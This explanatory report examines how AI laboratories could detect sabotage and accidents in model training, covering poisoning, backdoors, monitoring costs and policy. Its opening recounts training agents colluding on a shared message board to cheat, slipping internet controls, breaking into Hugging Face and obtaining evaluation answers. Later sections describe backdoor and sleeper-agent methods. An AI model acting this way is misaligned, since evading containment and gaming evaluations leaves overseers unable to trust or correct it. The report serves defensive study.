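In May 2026, OpenAI agents in training worked out how to use the company's infrastructure as a message board. They used it to get help from one another with difficult tasks, some of which were impossible to solve without hacking or other misbehavior. OpenAI shut the board down, but in July some models created another while the company was evaluating their cybersecurity abilities. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledges in its technical report, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

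Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's investigation, the main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, about two months after the earlier activity in training. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents in training, including their written reasoning, the tools they access and the actions they take.

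The behavior in May could easily have looked like progress on a reward curve, since agents that help each other cheat pass more tasks. Any success on a task that is impossible to solve honestly is evidence of cheating, but a developer would recognize it only by logging results for each task and knowing that this one was impossible.

The July attack also gave the models solutions to cybersecurity problems that they had been unable to solve. Developers rely on evaluations to find out things that training curves don't show, but the scores are no longer an independent check if agents can obtain the answers.

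### What the published cases leave out

A laboratory can disclose only the errors it has found, and it chooses which of those to publish. In its article about Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the training signal. OpenAI later found through a scan that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic, which would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

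The number of published incidents is weak evidence of which company has the safest training process. A company that looks harder for errors will find more of them, and a company that reports them openly may look worse than one that doesn't. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many runs each company checked and how thoroughly.

The published accounts omit details that would help outsiders judge them. Anthropic removed some passages to protect intellectual property or to avoid helping people misuse its models. OpenAI added information at the request of its reviewer, Redwood Research, but Redwood still concluded that the evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

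All the incidents in this section came from training errors or from the models' own behavior, so they offer little evidence about how well laboratories would detect a saboteur. Anthropic has measures to limit data poisoning and other deliberate corruption of its training data, but says it cannot definitively rule out such attacks.

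## What a laboratory's monitoring would have to catch and where it would fail

A laboratory has to watch for sabotage and accidents, and few signals are good at detecting both. The table rates six kinds of evidence against each of six threats. "Useful" means the evidence caught most cases in at least one published test resembling the threat. "Weak" means it missed many cases or raised too many false alarms. "Untested" means researchers don't appear to have published a suitable test.

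| Threat | Loss and gradient curves | Per-example scores | Attribution | Checkpoint diff | Behavior and activation tests | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons web text | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Weak | Weak |
| An insider alters fine-tuning data or code | Weak | Useful | Weak | Useful | Weak | Useful |
| A supplier delivers an altered model | Untested | Untested | Untested | Useful | Weak | Useful |
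| An AI agent changes graders or logs | Weak | Untested | Untested | Untested | Useful | Untested |
| Hardware computes wrong results | Weak | Untested | Untested | Untested | Weak | Useful |
| The model learns something unintended | Weak | Untested | Useful | Useful | Useful | Weak |

Replay's "weak" marks against web poison and unintended learning are based on reasoning alone. Repeating a training run exactly reproduces the same faulty model. Laboratories already log loss and gradient curves, but these are not useful against any of the six threats.

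### Reading the table by threat

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how to protect AI systems from secret modification, reports that an outsider has already poisoned a real model. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1 was later trained on it. Users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Most of this row is marked "untested" because the large pretraining experiments tested whether poisoning works but did not test detectors.

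An insider has more control than an outside attacker. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an insider can study the company's data filters and write poisoned data to get past them. They also suspect that companies check fine-tuning data less carefully than web text, since they expect attacks to come from the web. The "useful" marks in the insider row come mostly from tests on simple backdoors. In the harder Phantom Transfer attack, even a language-model judge given an exact description of the attack and the behavior it produced couldn't filter out the poisoned examples.

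Senior insiders are a special problem because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers may have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights.

Suppliers can deliver poisoned datasets or poisoned models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that either can let an attacker run commands on the computer of someone using a coding agent. Detecting a poisoned dataset is much like detecting an insider's changes. A finished model is harder to check because the buyer may not have the training data or logs.

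Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes editing fewer than ten neurons to turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, which misbehaves only under certain conditions. Banerjee and Aarne had given direct changes to weights a lower priority, because setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern and adding random noise sharply raises the loss. Editing so few neurons might do neither. But Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits.

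A buyer can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the model, to detect any change made after the developer released it. This won't reveal a backdoor that the developer trained into the original. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so behavioral tests are also unlikely to reveal one. Replay could help if the supplier provides a training transcript.

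AI agents could tamper with training as well. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a misaligned model that alters its successor's training to pass on its own goals. They thought current models probably lacked the ability, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face soon afterward, so it would be unwise to rely on that assessment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in isolated environments during research.

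The agent row is marked "useful" because activation monitors detected known ways of cheating on coding tasks, including altering a test report. The monitors might not detect different kinds of acts, such as changing a shared grader or deleting entries from a company's log.

Hardware faults have the clearest remedy, which is to repeat a sample of the calculations on another machine.

Three methods are marked "useful" for detecting unintended learning, but each has a condition. Attribution needs an example of the behavior, checkpoint diffs work best after narrow fine-tuning, and activation monitors need calibration for each new model. Content filters don't solve the problem either. Reddy and colleagues cite a study that fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples, many of them lists and math questions, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Attacks on the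 model's safety training then succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on 100 random examples.

### Before the run

A layered defense uses several imperfect checks, so that one may catch what another misses. It begins with records of the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend saving the web address and collection time of each pretraining document, and noting which model wrote each synthetic one. The model's identity matters because subliminal learning works only when the teacher and student come from the same base model. If a teacher turns out to have a bad trait, the laboratory can use these records to find everything it wrote.

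The laboratory should also make it hard for one person to change the data secretly. It can keep the files on write-once storage, require two people to approve each change, log every filter it applies, and periodically recompute the files' hashes. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filters among separate teams so that no insider knows all of them. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may make the filters worse, and leaves a few people with unusual power.

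Filters need testing because an attacker could replace or weaken them. In canary testing, the laboratory plants examples that it knows are bad and checks that the filters remove them. Suppose a filter misses a share m of bad examples. The chance that it catches all of k independent canaries is

(1 − m)ᵏ

If a filter misses a fraction m of examples like the canaries, its chance of catching all k canaries falls to 5 percent when k is about 3/m. So if it catches all 3,000 canaries in a test, the laboratory can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 examples of that kind. The result doesn't measure how well the filter catches attacks that don't resemble the canaries. The laboratory also needs a separate list of the canaries so that it can remove any that get through.

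Signatures can show which account approved a file, but attackers can steal accounts. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a June 2026 attack in which the operators of the Miasma worm hijacked publishing credentials, poisoned 32 software packages and released them with supply-chain signatures. Software that checked only the signatures would have accepted the poisoned packages. Requiring approval from a second person with separate credentials would make such an attack harder.

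### While the model trains

Checking a finished model's hash is easy because its weights don't change, but during training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed value to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, gradients, optimizer state, data and random seeds at each step, but expect storage to become a major obstacle.

The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion weights, so one copy takes up 750 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving the weights at all 450,000 steps would take about 340 petabytes, while saving them every 250 steps would take 1.35 petabytes. Optimizer states would add several times as much. A 32-byte hash for every step would take only 14 megabytes in total.

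The laboratory can link these hashes so that nobody can quietly edit an old record:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function, and each record could include the step's data, code version, loss and weights. Changing record 1,000 changes its hash and every later one. If someone outside the training team regularly receives a copy of the latest hash, an insider can't rewrite the history without creating a mismatch with those copies. The chain doesn't prove that a record was accurate when the software wrote it.

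Engineers would run stability alarms and recomputation alongside this log. They would also need to save rewards for each task and a sample of exactly what the graders received, because several disclosed errors would not have appeared in the average reward.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests of behavior and internal activity at every checkpoint. A laboratory could run low-compute activation monitors often and use the results to choose checkpoints for longer behavioral tests. It should also test some checkpoints at random, because the monitors may miss a behavior that nobody calibrated them for.

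OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would become a safety case, an organized argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI describes matching their rigor as an aspiration. Even with a simpler document, someone would have to explain unresolved alarms before training resumed.

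### After training

An audit of the finished model can start by comparing the checkpoints from before and after each stage of fine-tuning. The auditor tests any unexpected words or features the comparison reveals by putting them in prompts. If a prompt produces harmful behavior, the auditor uses the model's answer as the query for training-data attribution, then retrains the model without the highest-ranked examples.

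OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests and monitoring with adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's alignment. Stress-testing could reveal behavior that ordinary prompts don't. Before release, a second team should confirm that the approved checkpoint is the one being deployed, and regular hash checks can detect a later swap.

Some backdoors may still get through, so Banerjee and Aarne include AI control, which means limiting what a possibly compromised model can do and watching its actions after deployment.

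### What scoring and reading would cost

*GradSentry* reports a scoring time of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a model of 7 billion weights. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on roughly 155 million documents, so scoring all of them at that speed would take

155,000,000 × 0.02 s ≈ 860 processor-hours

155,000,000 × 0.05 s ≈ 2,150 processor-hours

A hundred processors could finish in less than a day.

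These estimates are probably somewhat low, since the scored examples included short questions and answers. Reading a 1,680-token document with a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2 × 7 billion × 1,680, or 24 trillion, operations. A processor sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would need about 60 milliseconds per document, or roughly 2,500 hours in total. That is about 18 percent of the computation needed to train the 13-billion-weight model. A smaller scoring model would need less computation, but Reddy and colleagues found that reducing its size lowered quality too much.

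K2-Horizon's flagship trained on 58 times as much text. Scoring that text at the published speeds would take between 50,000 and 125,000 processor-hours, which is expensive, but a company that can afford such a training run could afford it.

Reading the flagged documents could cost far more. The table uses the false-alarm estimates for the smaller collection, which range from 93,000 to 13.7 million clean documents. The costs are based on one minute per document, $50 an hour for a reader and $3 an hour for a processor.

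| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score all documents | 860 to 2,150 processor-hours | $2,600 to $6,500 |
| Read 93,000 flagged documents | 1,550 hours | $78,000 |
| Read 13.7 million flagged documents | 228,000 hours | $11 million |

One person working full time would need more than a century to finish the largest reading task. A language model could read much faster and would probably recognize crude poison such as gibberish, but relying on a model is risky, as the judge's failure in the Phantom Transfer experiment shows.

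A laboratory that only wants to know whether its data contains poison can read a random sample of the documents its filter flags. If the filter flags all 250 poisoned documents along with 93,000 clean ones, a sample of 1,000 has a 93 percent chance of including at least one poisoned document, and one person could read it in about 17 hours. With 13.7 million false alarms, the chance falls to less than 2 percent, so reducing the false positive rate helps much more than making the scorer faster. This also assumes that the reader recognizes the poison, which is doubtful for a subtle false claim or software bug.

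Discarding flagged documents without reading them avoids this cost. If an attacker needs n poisoned documents in the final dataset and the filter catches a share r, the attacker has to get about

n / (1 − r)

documents as far as the filter. For 250 documents, this means 25,000 with a filter that catches 99 percent and 250,000 with one that catches 99.9 percent. Banerjee and Aarne use the same arithmetic to argue that filters need extraordinary accuracy. In their example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the larger number still amounts to only 0.00029 percent of the data.

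Filtering looks more hopeful in absolute numbers. By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker posting comments would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training set. A further filter that caught 99.9 percent of the pages that still got through would raise the number of attempts to nearly 190 million. But no published filter has achieved this against subtle poison in pretraining data, and one that did might discard too much useful text.

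### Controls first or detection first

The strongest reason to invest first in access controls and records is that they work even when nobody can recognize the harmful behavior. Two-person approval can stop an insider from adding a backdoor that no detector would have found. It is especially useful against brief tampering, which random replay would probably miss, and against the theoretical backdoors that require an attacker to secretly choose the random numbers.

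Good records also improve detection. Attribution can't find a poisoned example if somebody has deleted it from the saved dataset, and a checkpoint diff is misleading if somebody has replaced the earlier checkpoint. Hashes and logs take few resources compared with training. The bigger drawback is the delay for researchers, who change code and data constantly. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these controls cause enough friction to discourage companies from adopting them.

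Laboratories need detection partly because access controls don't stop every threat. A perfect record of where a web page came from doesn't show whether the page is poisoned. An approved fine-tuning dataset can still cause emergent misalignment, and an authorized grader can still reward cheating. Most training problems that laboratories have disclosed were accidents of this sort.

Disclosures may understate sabotage, though. Banerjee suggests that the public never hears about the most successful operations, because victims don't want to publicize them and attackers have no reason to. That is a reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show how common sabotage is.

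The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. For example, a laboratory that relies on reading its models' written reasoning would lose much of its protection if later models reasoned less openly.

A laboratory could reasonably start by securing its data, code, graders and logs and testing for unintended learning, since both are practical now. Detecting rare poison in pretraining data deserves research funding, but a laboratory can't yet rely on it as a safeguard.

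### How the monitoring can fail

The person or agent under suspicion may control the evidence. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, slightly altered copies of old statistics were almost impossible to tell from real ones. A separate team could catch some false entries by loading a saved checkpoint, recomputing the loss on the next batch and comparing it with the log. This takes little computation, but it only works if the checkpoint and data are trustworthy. Sending logs immediately to a system that the training team can't edit also helps, but the training software could still send false numbers.

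Engineers may come to treat alarms as routine. The K2-Horizon runs had more than 1,300 loss spikes and no known attack, so an engineer would have good reason to assume the next spike is harmless. Engineers can also misjudge more informative signals, as Anthropic did with the early hints of Mythos Preview's recklessness. A laboratory could measure this problem by planting known faults and counting how many its staff investigate. It could also require staff to give a written reason for dismissing certain alarms, such as those raised when a model succeeds at a task that cannot be solved honestly.

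Alarm thresholds become outdated as training enters a new phase or models get larger. K2-Horizon's restart threshold would have been too low for the second phase of training, and an activation monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger one. Frequent retuning creates a security problem, because anyone who can raise a threshold can silence the alarm. Threshold changes therefore need the same approval and logging as changes to training code.

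For some behaviors, an investigator has nothing to search for in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on inductive backdoors, in which a model works out both the trigger and the harmful response by generalizing from its training data. Neither has to appear in that data, so searching it for suspicious phrases would find nothing. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such backdoors from the data. Checkpoint diffs might provide a clue, but only if the change stands out from everything else the model learned.

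### What current rules ask for

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board.

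The companies later agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for completing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

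Monitoring alignment during training would cover at least some unintended learning. Mascellino's description of the four layers doesn't mention where training data comes from or whether anyone has tampered with data, code, checkpoints or logs. The companies could still include checks on these in their own standards. An auditor could then ask for canary test results, a record of who approved each change to the graders, and proof that the training team can't edit the logs.

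The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. Developers of the most capable models must maintain adequate cybersecurity and document the origin of their training data. The Act mentions data poisoning in its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not in its main list of duties for developers of general-purpose models. If the Commission tested only the finished model, it would have as much trouble finding a backdoor as any other auditor. Records of the data and training would give it more evidence.

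Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on protecting models throughout development, and that the US government organize exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. Such exercises could test detectors on realistic pretraining poison.
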